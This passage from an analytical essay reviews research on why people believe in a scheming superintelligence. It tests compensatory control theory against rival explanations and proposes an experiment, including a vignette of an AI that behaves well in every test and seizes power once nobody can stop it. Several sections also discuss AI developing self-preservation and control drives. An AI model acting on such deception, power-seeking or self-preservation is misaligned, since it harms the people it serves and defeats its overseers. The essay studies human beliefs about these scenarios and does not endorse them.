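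Critics of warnings about extinction often complain that these warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Participants outside the control group read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms such as discrimination, or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

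In the last and largest experiment, 4,800 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. They rated existential risks lower than immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. The similar impact ratings are surprising, since extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps participants did not picture extinction very concretely.

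Headlines about catastrophe slightly raised the perceived capability of AI to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

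This ranking doesn't rule out a need for order. People have seen AI produce false news and biased decisions, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so we would expect them to rate the superintelligence as less likely even if a need for order made it somewhat more believable. The ten-year limit also means that someone who expected a catastrophe in twenty years would have to rate it as unlikely. And AI has become much more capable since 2024. But if a need for order does favour the catastrophic story, its influence is too weak to make people rank that story first.

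*What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports a more recent survey with a longer list of risks. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, job losses fourth, and concentration of power fifth. The gradual handing over of control to AI systems ranked seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. The differences below the top three were small, so the gap between seventh and thirteenth place means little. Superintelligence still had an average rating above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

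In each of the top three concerns, people deliberately use AI against other people. Familiarity explains this ranking at least as well as a need for someone to blame, because scams and false news are already familiar, and job losses, which need no culprit, came close behind. A supporter of the theory could still point out that human culprits fit the enemy studies better than a superintelligence does.

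An older survey included statements closer to the idea of an AI that seizes power. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most of 402 Americans rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano collected these answers in June 2023, so the results are a poor guide to current opinion.

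### Why extinction makes a weak campaign message

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI risk would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set.

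Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and they came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and, according to terror management theory, respond to them by defending the views they already hold. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to AI.

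If people do avoid thinking about death, the idea of a scheming superintelligence is less likely to comfort them, because they can't take comfort from a story they refuse to think about. The enemies in the experiments by Sullivan and colleagues threatened a person's luck or their candidate's election. People may react differently to an enemy that kills everyone.

The message test is limited as evidence about belief, however. Respondents had to choose a least compelling message in every set, so a theme could come last and still be fairly persuasive. They also judged what would make them act, and someone who was sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone might see no point in signing a petition. Finally, a message about extinction may not make people think of a scheming AI. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as a "diffuse" threat, whereas the argument about a need for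 order depends on a scheming AI being a specific one.

The same researchers also held focus groups, in which feelings of lost control did come up. Participants from a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, who use AI a lot and worry about their jobs, described AI as part of a wider loss of control. Of those the paper quotes, one person from Illinois blamed rich people and "the tech bros", who "just see dollar signs", and another from Florida blamed capitalism. None of those quoted blamed AI itself. Other participants worried about their jobs but rarely connected the worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. These are a few remarks that researchers selected, but they show that people who feel they are losing control because of AI can respond in ways other than believing that AI is scheming.

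### People who expect a catastrophe

An average can hide a minority with very different views. Some AI researchers and safety advocates consider an AI takeover likely, and a need for order could in principle explain their beliefs even if it doesn't explain the general public's.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives figures for two such groups. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5%, but some very large estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. The second group attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median was between 40% and 60%. The two groups are only roughly comparable, because the question was worded slightly differently and people who choose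 to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Neither figure measures belief in a scheming AI. A researcher could give a high probability without imagining a hostile machine if they expected gradual disempowerment, or expected terrorists to use AI to build a biological weapon.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) distinguishes experts who think of AI as a tool from those who think of it as an agent. The tool view includes the belief that future AI systems will have no goals or drives of their own, while the agent view includes the belief that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

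The table compares the wording of these surveys.

| Source | What people judged | Does it require a scheming AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | Superintelligence that "gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity" | No. The AI is powerful but need not be hostile or deceptive |
| Travis M. | "humans having less agency and less control over decision-making and the future" | No. Nobody has to intend the loss |
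| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No. Accidents, misuse and gradual change all count |
| Hedrih | "I worry that AI will take over the world" | No, though it suggests an AI that acts against people |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI | No. The AI has goals of its own but need not hide them |

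About half of the people in the Clearer Thinking survey also read a longer description of each concern. In the description of superintelligence, an AI told to make as much money as possible stops anyone from interfering. The AI acts against people, but it doesn't pretend to be harmless first.

Experts' views of AI as an agent were correlated with their knowledge of particular ideas. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek survival and resources, were less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23). Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check unaided, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. Reading about these ideas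 may have changed the experts' minds, or those who already worried about AI may have read more about it.

A need for order can explain this minority's views only if its members feel less in control of their lives than similar people who think a takeover is unlikely. No published study seems to have compared the two groups, and the difference could run in either direction. Most AI researchers have skills that employers want, which should help them feel in control. But some may feel powerless to change the direction of their field, and a safety advocate who has spent years asking companies to slow down may feel this even more strongly.

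Researchers would also have to choose the comparison group carefully. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to think about extinction and still act effectively. If so, people in AI safety differ from the public in at least one way unrelated to a lack of control. It would be fairer to compare them with colleagues in the same profession. The researchers would have to ask about control over life in general before mentioning AI.

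### Perceived control and fear of AI

Several studies relate some form of control to fear or suspicion of AI, though none covers a scheming superintelligence. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful because it measured people's sense of control without mentioning AI. In July 2023, 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine answered questions about their locus of control, meaning how far they believed that their own actions, fate or other people determined what happened to them. They also rated their fear of things such as robots that make their own decisions.

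People who thought that fate or others ran their lives were slightly more afraid (r = 0.11). Belief in one's own influence was almost unrelated to fear (r = 0.04), and the small correlation was opposite to the theory's prediction. Neither belief had a significant direct link to fear after the researchers accounted for discomfort with uncertainty, country, gender and whether people lived in a city.

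Poor measurement could have hidden a stronger relation. The researchers used only two statements to measure belief in outside influences, and people's answers to the two did not agree well. The reliability of this measure was 0.45, where 1 would mean that it contained no random error, and the reliability of the fear scale was 0.77. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be with perfect measures:

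corrected r = r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other) = 0.11 / √(0.45 × 0.77) ≈ 0.19

A correlation of 0.19 is still small, since differences in this belief would account for less than 4% of the differences in fear. The participants were also mostly women in their early twenties who had received the survey through friends, so the result may not hold for other people.

Discomfort with uncertainty was more closely related to fear of AI. Kerbage and colleagues measured two forms of it, which correlated with that fear at 0.24 and 0.20. Compensatory control theory predicts that a powerful adversary would relieve some of this discomfort, so the correlations don't clearly support it. The simplest interpretation of the survey is that people who dislike uncertainty fear autonomous machines because the machines are unpredictable.

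Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger correlation in *Suspicious of AI?*, and their survey comes closest to measuring belief in an AI adversary. They asked 300 Americans whether they agreed with ten conspiracy theories about AI. Five were about governments or companies using AI against the public, and five were about the AI itself conspiring, for example by collecting information on people "in order to monitor and control humanity". The more people felt they lacked control, the more they believed these theories (r = 0.54).

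However, the question about control began with the words "because of AI" and asked whether important areas of the participant's life were uncontrollable. Someone who agrees already believes AI is taking control away from them, so it's not surprising that they are also more suspicious of AI. The correlation was less than half as strong in the studies by Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, which asked about control in general. Few participants in the AI survey felt much loss of control, and the average was 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 7.

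Zhao and colleagues also tested which feelings might explain why people who see AI as more autonomous believe more in conspiracies about it. Perceived threat to society accounted for over three times as much of this link as lack of control did (0.107 against 0.031). People who suspected AI itself also tended to suspect governments and companies (the correlation was 0.78), so the researchers combined the two kinds of belief into a single score. Their main analysis therefore can't show whether people who feel they lack control are especially drawn to theories that blame AI itself.

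Research on AI anxiety has a similar problem with definitions. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* defines AI anxiety as fear and unease about a perceived loss of control over AI systems, so a correlation between AI anxiety and feeling out of control would partly follow from the definition. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a common questionnaire, covers other worries. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives examples of the scale's 21 statements, which are about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, depending on it and finding humanoid machines scary, so a person could score high on all of these without having heard of a treacherous turn.

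*Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* found that students with a stronger sense of controllability felt less threatened by AI, but the relation was weak (standardised coefficient β = −0.135). Having too much to do (β = 0.324) and feeling that effort goes unrewarded (β = 0.341) were stronger predictors of feeling threatened. *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people with a sense of personal control had more positive experiences with AI. Both results fit compensatory control theory, but almost any theory would predict that people who feel able to cope are less afraid of a new technology.

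People can also differ in how much control they feel over a catastrophe itself. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked 1,409 Americans about the end of the world, including how much influence they personally had over it. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Those who felt some control over it were more willing to accept drastic action by governments, while those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. The reported results are not specific to AI, but they suggest that people who agree that the end is near can differ in how much control they feel. This is another reason to distinguish campaigners who hope to stop superintelligence from fatalists.

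Even in a well-designed study, researchers could mistake general worry about AI for a particular fear of superintelligence. In *Study Report*, a more technical account of the Clearer Thinking survey, Travis M. found that people who worried about one AI risk tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two of the 16 concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. If people who feel powerless fear superintelligence more than other people do, they might also be more afraid of AI plagiarism and low-quality AI articles, and a need for a powerful enemy would be a strange explanation for that. To support the theory, a study would have to show that perceived control predicts belief in a scheming AI more strongly than it predicts other worries about AI. No study listed here has tested that.

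### How AI changes people's sense of control

Even if researchers found such a correlation, it could arise because thinking about AI makes people feel less in control. The best evidence for this is the experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in which 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of how the government handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some versions, human officials did the work. In others, AI did the work and the text described its benefits. A third set added a warning to the description of AI, for example that the state might come to depend on it and lose the human expertise to manage without it.

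People then rated their agreement with two statements, that the country was losing control over important government decisions and that "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions affecting their lives. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.14 when the text described officials doing the work and 5.43 when it included a warning about dependence on AI. The 45.4% and 81.6% given earlier are the shares of people who scored above the midpoint. Even the purely favourable description of AI increased the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points, although it also raised trust in the government.

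The warning about dependence had an effect of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, whereas the recall task in the replication of Kay's God study barely changed people's sense of control. Reading a few paragraphs about AI may therefore lower felt control far more than a task psychologists designed to lower it. However, the two results are not fully comparable, because the AI experiment measured control over government and the replication measured control over one's own life. People who had just read that the state might lose control may also have repeated this in their answers without feeling any less able to run their lives.

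The warning described a diffuse AI risk and mentioned no hostile machine. A more complicated version of the theory is therefore possible, in which learning about a diffuse risk makes people feel less in control, and they then come to believe in an AI adversary. The researchers measured trust, felt control and support for using more AI in government, so their results can't show whether anyone came to believe in such an adversary.

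Warnings about superintelligence may have a similar effect on people's sense of control. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who had followed experts' discussions of AI risk and was "genuinely terrified", to the point of panicking about dying young. Other people wrote about futures in which technology dominated humanity completely. These posts can't show how common the reaction is, and people who were already anxious may have been more likely to look for such discussions. But the posts are easier to explain if the belief makes people feel powerless than if it relieves that feeling.

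*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that many users felt AI had increased their agency, though some noticed no gain. Users with stable daily lives tended to rely on AI in more limited ways and reported smaller gains. Users who lacked confidence in their own judgement often deferred to the AI and blamed themselves when something went wrong, so their sense of ability rose and fell with the AI's performance.

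An experiment on writing with AI gave less clear results. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025), employed people came to feel slightly more in control of outcomes and unemployed people slightly less. But people who wrote with AI did not differ significantly from those who wrote without it, so the change may have had little to do with AI.

If regular use does make some people feel more capable, it could produce a correlation between low perceived control and fear of AI without either causing the other. People who use AI every day might gain confidence from it and also fear it less because they know it better. An insecure job could produce the same correlation by making a person feel powerless and giving them a good reason to fear AI. To find out whether low perceived control or fear comes first, researchers would need a long-running survey like the New Zealand one, with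 separate questions about a scheming AI and other AI risks.

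## Other explanations, and an experiment that would separate them

Suppose a long-running survey found that people who come to feel powerless then start to believe in a scheming AI. A need for order would be one explanation, but people could also find the idea of a hostile machine compelling for reasons that apply equally to those who feel in control of their lives. Psychologists have studied several of these reasons, mostly in work unrelated to AI, and each leads to a prediction that differs from compensatory control theory's.

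### Threat without a loss of control

An AI's agency seems to worry people even when nobody has threatened their sense of control. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, asked Americans to read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In one version Corion could not turn itself on and never acted independently, while in the other it could turn itself on at any time and choose its own goals. For example, when a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on and read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. Participants then rated statements about AI in general, such as that it may harm future generations.

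Three of the four experiments varied Corion's autonomy, while experiment 2 varied only its sentience (its capacity to sense and feel). The table's effect sizes for experiments 3 and 4 come from the published F statistics, using d ≈ 2√(F/N), where N is the number of participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm from AI (d) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | 0.025 |
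| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.043 |

The effects are small, averaging about 0.17 when weighted by sample size, and the largest experiment found the smallest effect. But Corion hid nothing and hurt nobody, so a machine that schemed might well have a larger effect. Autonomy didn't change support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments.

Sentience raised perceived harm in experiment 2 (d = 0.32) but not in experiments 3 and 4, where the text also specified whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers who learn that a machine has feelings also assume that it acts independently. Readers in experiment 2 did assume this, by a wide margin (d = 1.64). So people seem to worry more about a machine's autonomy than about its sentience.

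The experiments did not measure perceived control. Reading about an independent machine may have made people feel less in control, as reading about a government's dependence on AI did in the British experiment. But in compensatory control theory, the loss of control comes first and the belief in a powerful agent follows. Here, reading about the machine's independence was enough to raise the perceived threat, and any loss of control would have resulted from that reading.

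### Intended harm looks larger

A scheming AI acts intentionally, and people tend to overestimate intentional harm. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013), participants judged identical harms as worse if they were intentional. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cut his employees' pay. Those told he did it on purpose rated the harm 39% larger than those told it was a mistake.

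The employees lost the same amount of money in both versions, but a worker whose boss cuts wages deliberately also has reason to fear what the boss will do next. Some of the extra harm could therefore be real. Ames and Fiske's experiment on a water shortage avoids this problem because its 55 participants only had to estimate a sum. They watched a list of damages go by, such as $600 for lost crops, which totaled $2,862. Those who believed a man had diverted a river on purpose gave an average estimate of $5,120, and the others gave $2,753. The overestimate persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate.

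Published accounts disagree about what the other participants read. According to Scientific American, the man diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* gives a drought as the cause. A drought is a good parallel to a diffuse AI risk because it has no culprit, whereas an accidental diversion still leaves a careless man to blame.

A superintelligence of the kind MIRI describes would be indifferent to people, which seemed to make it a poor scapegoat, but its lack of hatred may matter less here. Readers magnified the harm the chief executive did even though he didn't hate his employees and cut their pay so that they would work harder for future profits. An AI that knowingly hurt people to achieve some other goal would resemble him.

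If a scheming AI is so gripping because of its intent, people should rate damage from it as worse than equal damage from a diffuse risk, whether or not they feel in control, but they need not think a scheming AI is any more likely. Compensatory control theory predicts a change in what people believe is happening, mainly among people who feel they lack control.

The two explanations overlap. Ames and Fiske found that a desire to blame accounted for the magnification, and their later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, links it to "social prediction and control". Somebody who harms others on purpose may do it again unless they are stopped, so people have a practical reason to dwell on the damage. But because that reason concerns the offender's future conduct, it applies equally to a reader who has a secure job and good health.

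### Looking for a mind

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2010 that people who see suffering look for a mind behind it, and may settle on God when they find no human to blame. On this view, harm seems to need both a victim and a responsible agent, and people supply whichever is missing.

Experiments have shown that people who see a wrongdoer will imagine a victim. In one that Scientific American reports, participants read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Those who read that a nurse cut off her food supply to make money thought Ann was more conscious and more able to feel pain than did those who read that a nurse looked after her well. The result was the same when the victim was a robot or a corpse. Gray and Wegner's proposal about AI-like cases depends on the reverse, that people who see a victim will imagine an agent, and these experiments support that only by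 analogy.

If the proposal is right, people should suspect intent more when they see more suffering. A family that lost its savings through a fault in a trading program might suspect that the program did it on purpose, and more strongly if the loss ruined them. Their general sense of control should make no difference. This explanation fits past harm better than a future takeover, which has no victims yet.

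People also attribute minds to machines that behave unpredictably. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a study in which Adam Waytz and colleagues asked people about various products. Participants were more likely to attribute human qualities to the products that behaved unpredictably, and brain scans showed activity in the regions people use to think about other people's mental states. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, says that nobody wonders about a car that starts, but when it won't start, "you give it a mind. You get angry at it."

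The motive behind this is effectance motivation, the desire to understand one's surroundings and act on them effectively. *Social Cognition Unbound* lists it as one of three main reasons people treat nonhuman things as human. The other two are a desire for company and how easily a thing brings human traits to mind. A chatbot that gives a brilliant answer and then an absurd one could prompt people to wonder what it is really trying to do.

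This is the closest rival to compensatory control theory, so close that *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites Gray and Wegner, Waytz's group and Kay's 2010 experiment on God together as evidence that people who want control and predictability are quicker to see minds. The two explanations differ in the trigger. In Waytz's study, the product itself was unpredictable. Under compensatory control theory, a lost job or an illness should also make people believe in a scheming AI, even if every AI system they use is reliable. Researchers can separately vary how predictable an AI system is and how much control people feel they have over the rest of their lives.

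People can see a mind in a machine without fearing it. When Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator, those whose self-driving car had a name and a soothing female voice trusted it more than those whose car drove silently. If people see minds in AI in order to understand it, they could easily see friendly ones.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The explanations so far all depend on someone or something intending harm. Research on risk perception suggests that a hazard can be terrifying without any agent behind it.

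The psychologist Paul Slovic's 1987 account of risk perception grew out of surveys such as the one in *Rating the Risks*. Participants gave a score of 10 to the least risky of 30 activities and technologies, and scored the others in proportion. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both rated nuclear power the riskiest, but experts thought it much less risky. The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, while the public's followed it only moderately.

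Participants also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, including how involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic the risks seemed. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad extreme on all nine. Almost 40% of them thought it would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

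Across the 30 hazards, the researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from how much people dreaded each hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. The fit is close partly because calling a technology dreadful is nearly the same as calling it risky. But it does show that people can fear a technology intensely without believing that anyone is plotting with it.

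*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies the same framework to AI, which it describes as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Controllability here refers to the hazard, so people who feel very much in control of their own lives can still think that nobody could stop a runaway AI.

Slovic's account predicts that a machine will frighten everyone more if nobody can control it. It also predicts that gradual disempowerment will be as frightening as a scheming AI if people find the two equally dreadful and unfamiliar. Compensatory control theory predicts that, even then, the scheming AI will keep an advantage among people who feel powerless, and that believing in it will make them feel more in control.

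### Stories that spread

A treacherous machine also makes a good film. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to threats. Weber used the term for people whom others treat as having superhuman or exceptional powers. Agar and Vilaça's main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. They compare it with climate change much as conservationists might compare the Siberian tiger with an endangered mole-rat.

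Agar and Vilaça combine this with two ideas from other researchers. The economist Robert Shiller argues that simple stories spread like viruses and influence what people do with their money. The psychologist Elke Weber argues that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one thing leaves less for another. Agar and Vilaça conclude that people probably worry too much about Skynet and too little about less exciting dangers.

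This is an argument without data, and they decline to estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves. The evidence on AI is mixed for one part of the argument, the idea that worry about catastrophe uses up a fixed supply. If it did, the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments should have reduced concern about AI's immediate harms, but they did not do so consistently. The experiments did not cover whether people worry less about the climate.

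The rest of the argument doesn't depend on people having a fixed supply of worry. Some of Agar and Vilaça's charismatic threats have no mind, such as cancer, which a bestselling book presents as an emperor with a biography, and the fungus that infects humanity in the television series *The Last of Us*. Agar and Vilaça also accept that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a sudden ice age, made climate change more gripping for a while, although climate scientists don't take its scenario seriously. So a skilful storyteller can apparently make a diffuse risk gripping, as *Terminator* did with AI.

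*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that bears on vividness. It compared stories about AI harming an identifiable person with stories about statistical victims. The stories about identifiable people left readers slightly more concerned (a difference of 0.06 on the researchers' scale, p = 0.016). How vivid people found the stories accounted for about 0.04 of that difference, and perceived control accounted for 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01.

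That counts against perceived control as the explanation for this effect. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the stories differed in their victims and the researchers did not set out to compare villains with accidents. The analysis also relies on correlations between people's ratings, so some other feature of the stories could have made them seem both more vivid and more worrying.

If vividness explains the appeal of a scheming AI, a diffuse risk described just as vividly should hold people's attention equally well, and people who feel powerless should respond no differently from anyone else.

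### Reasons

Some people may believe in a scheming AI because they found an argument for it convincing. Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that changes because of new evidence from worry that changes for other reasons, such as a well-acted film. They think the achievements of ChatGPT justified "worrying a bit more", though they attribute part of the recent rise in worry to stories. Laboratory findings of AI misbehaviour would also count as evidence.

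Expert opinion is a rough check on whether everyone is drawn to the same story. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose from a list of 24 AI risks the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them (3/24), so even the most popular risk got only about twice that share.

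If the experts shared a strong tendency to believe in one hostile machine, their answers would be unlikely to vary this much. They could still share a weak one, and the question covered only five years. The experts also specialise in different subjects and will have seen different evidence.

If people judge the idea of a scheming AI by the evidence, they should find it more believable after reading a good argument than a bad one, and an estimate of 20% should move them more than an estimate of 1%. A control threat, such as recalling a time when they were powerless, should have no effect. If a need for order contributes to the belief, the threat should make people accept the idea more readily and be less sensitive to the quality of the argument.

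Feeling a lack of control and reading about AI risk can both contribute to the belief. A person might first take an interest in AI risk because life felt chaotic, then read for two years and end up with beliefs that rest on what they read. A survey that found this person both powerless and worried would not show how much of the worry came from the powerlessness and how much from the reading.

### The missing experiment

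No published experiment appears to have threatened people's sense of control and then compared their belief in a scheming AI with their belief in an equally serious diffuse risk. Most of the materials for such an experiment already exist.

Researchers would begin with the control threat. Whitson and Galinsky's fourth experiment is the best model because everyone recalled a threatening event and only the amount of control differed. To limit dropouts, the comparison group could be asked to recall an event they had a lot of influence over instead of one they fully controlled. Researchers should test the task on separate participants first, compare dropouts between the groups, and not mention AI in the instructions.

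Each participant would then read one of three texts. Two use the same words to describe people permanently losing the ability to decide their own future, and both give a 10% chance of this happening by 2060. In the agentic text, a single AI system has a goal of its own, behaves well in every test and seizes power once nobody can stop it. In the diffuse text, firms and governments hand over one task after another to AI systems, none of which has a goal of its own, until people have no influence left. Neither text contains a human villain. The third text is about something harmless, such as the history of maps.

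The two AI texts should have the same number of steps and describe the outcome in identical words. Before the experiment starts, the researchers should check that other readers find the texts equally vivid and easy to follow. They should not also rewrite the texts until readers judge the outcomes equally severe. If intent makes harm look larger, they would have to tone down the scheming AI to match the severity ratings, which would remove the effect they wanted to measure.

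The harmless text provides the neutral comparison that the second precognition experiment lacked. Suppose people felt more in control after reading about a scheming AI than after reading about gradual disempowerment. Without the harmless text, researchers could not tell whether the first story had comforted them or the second had depressed them.

After reading, participants would answer a general question about control over their lives, like the one in the enemy studies. Those who had read about AI would also estimate the chance that the scenario will happen. The text gives 10%, so the researchers would measure how far the estimates depart from that figure. Half would answer the control question first and half would give the estimate first, in case either answer affects the other. They would then rate how severe, dreadful and unfamiliar the outcome seemed, and report their mood. To measure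 attention, the researchers could offer a choice of further articles and record which one people opened.

The table gives the result each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Belief, attention and severity | Perceived control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory control | The control threat raises belief in the scheming AI more than belief in the diffuse risk | After a control threat, higher among readers of the scheming-AI text than of the harmless text |
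| Intended harm looks larger | Readers rate the scheming AI as more severe, with or without a control threat, but no more likely | No gain |
| A mind behind suffering | Readers suspect hidden intentions even in the diffuse text, and more so if it describes victims | No gain |
| Minds in unpredictable machines | Readers see more intention in an AI that behaves erratically, with or without a control threat | A possible gain, if a mind makes the machine easier to understand |
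| Dread and unfamiliarity | Fear of either scenario follows how dreadful and unfamiliar it seems | Lower after whichever scenario seems harder to control |
| Vividness | No difference, because the two texts are equally vivid | No difference |
| Reasons | Estimates depend on the stated 10% and the quality of the argument, with or without a control threat | No particular change |

The basic experiment separates compensatory control from the other explanations in the table, because only compensatory control requires the control threat to have a larger effect on belief in the scheming AI. It is less good at separating the other explanations from one another. To do that, researchers would need extra versions of the texts that vary whether there are suffering victims, whether the machine is erratic or steady, and whether the argument is strong or weak.

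Some results would not fit neatly into any of the rows. If the control threat raised belief in both scenarios equally, people might be looking for any orderly story, with or without an enemy, or they might just be gloomier. The mood question would help distinguish these explanations. If the threat raised belief in the scheming AI but readers felt no more in control afterwards, then powerlessness would make people more suspicious without the suspicion giving them any relief. Several of the conspiracy studies seem to show this pattern, which would count against the theory's claim that such beliefs compensate for a lost sense of control.

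### How many people it would take

For a simple comparison of two groups, with the usual 0.05 threshold and a power of 0.8, the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. An effect of d = 0.2 therefore takes about 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600.

The prediction that matters here is an interaction, a difference between two differences:

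D = (effect of the control threat on belief in the scheming AI) − (its effect on belief in the diffuse risk)

D combines four averages instead of two, and each adds random error, so the number of people needed per group doubles to about 32/D². If the control threat raised belief in the scheming AI by 0.2 standard deviations and did not change belief in the diffuse risk, D would be 0.2, and the experiment would need 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in all. If it also raised belief in the diffuse risk by 0.1, D would fall to 0.1 and the total would rise to 12,800. These totals exclude the groups that read the harmless text.

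Even 0.2 may be too high. Free recall lowered perceived control by almost 0.6 standard deviations in the study by Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt. In the survey by Kerbage and colleagues, fear of autonomous machines correlated at about 0.19, after correction for measurement error, with the belief that fate or other people run one's life. If we make the generous assumption that this whole correlation arose because powerlessness causes fear, the task should raise fear by about 0.6 × 0.19 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations. An experiment planned around a much larger effect would probably have too few participants to detect it.

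The experiment would need fewer participants if each one read both AI texts, in random order. Researchers could then compare each person's belief in one with their belief in the other, which removes much of the variation between people. Travis M. found an average correlation of 0.48 between people's worries about different AI risks. If the two beliefs were correlated that strongly, detecting a D of 0.1 would take roughly 3,300 people, half of them given the control threat, instead of 12,800.

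Participants who see both texts may guess what the study is about, so the researchers should also check the answers people gave after the first text alone. The question about control has to come right after the first text anyway, before the second text can affect the answers. A third of participants could read the history of maps first. With about 550 people in each group at that stage, the experiment could detect a gain in perceived control of about 0.17 standard deviations among those who received the control threat.

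At this sample size, a null result would also be informative, because the 95% confidence interval for D would extend only about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would suggest that a brief control threat has at most a very small effect on belief in a scheming AI. It would not rule out a larger effect from years of insecurity.

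## What the explanation would show about whether the belief is true

If the missing experiment favoured compensatory control theory, and later work confirmed all five premises of the argument about AI, psychologists would know why some people find a scheming superintelligence easier to believe in than harm that nobody intends. This would not show that those people are wrong. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, an online essay, comes close to concluding that they are, even without this evidence. It suggests that people with a strong need for control may be especially prone to fear a powerful AI, and it calls belief in AI doom a psychological projection.

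The essay also argues that fears of AI turning on humanity rest on speculation instead of physical evidence. That argument would be just as strong or weak if everyone who feared AI were calm and secure.

### Causes and reasons

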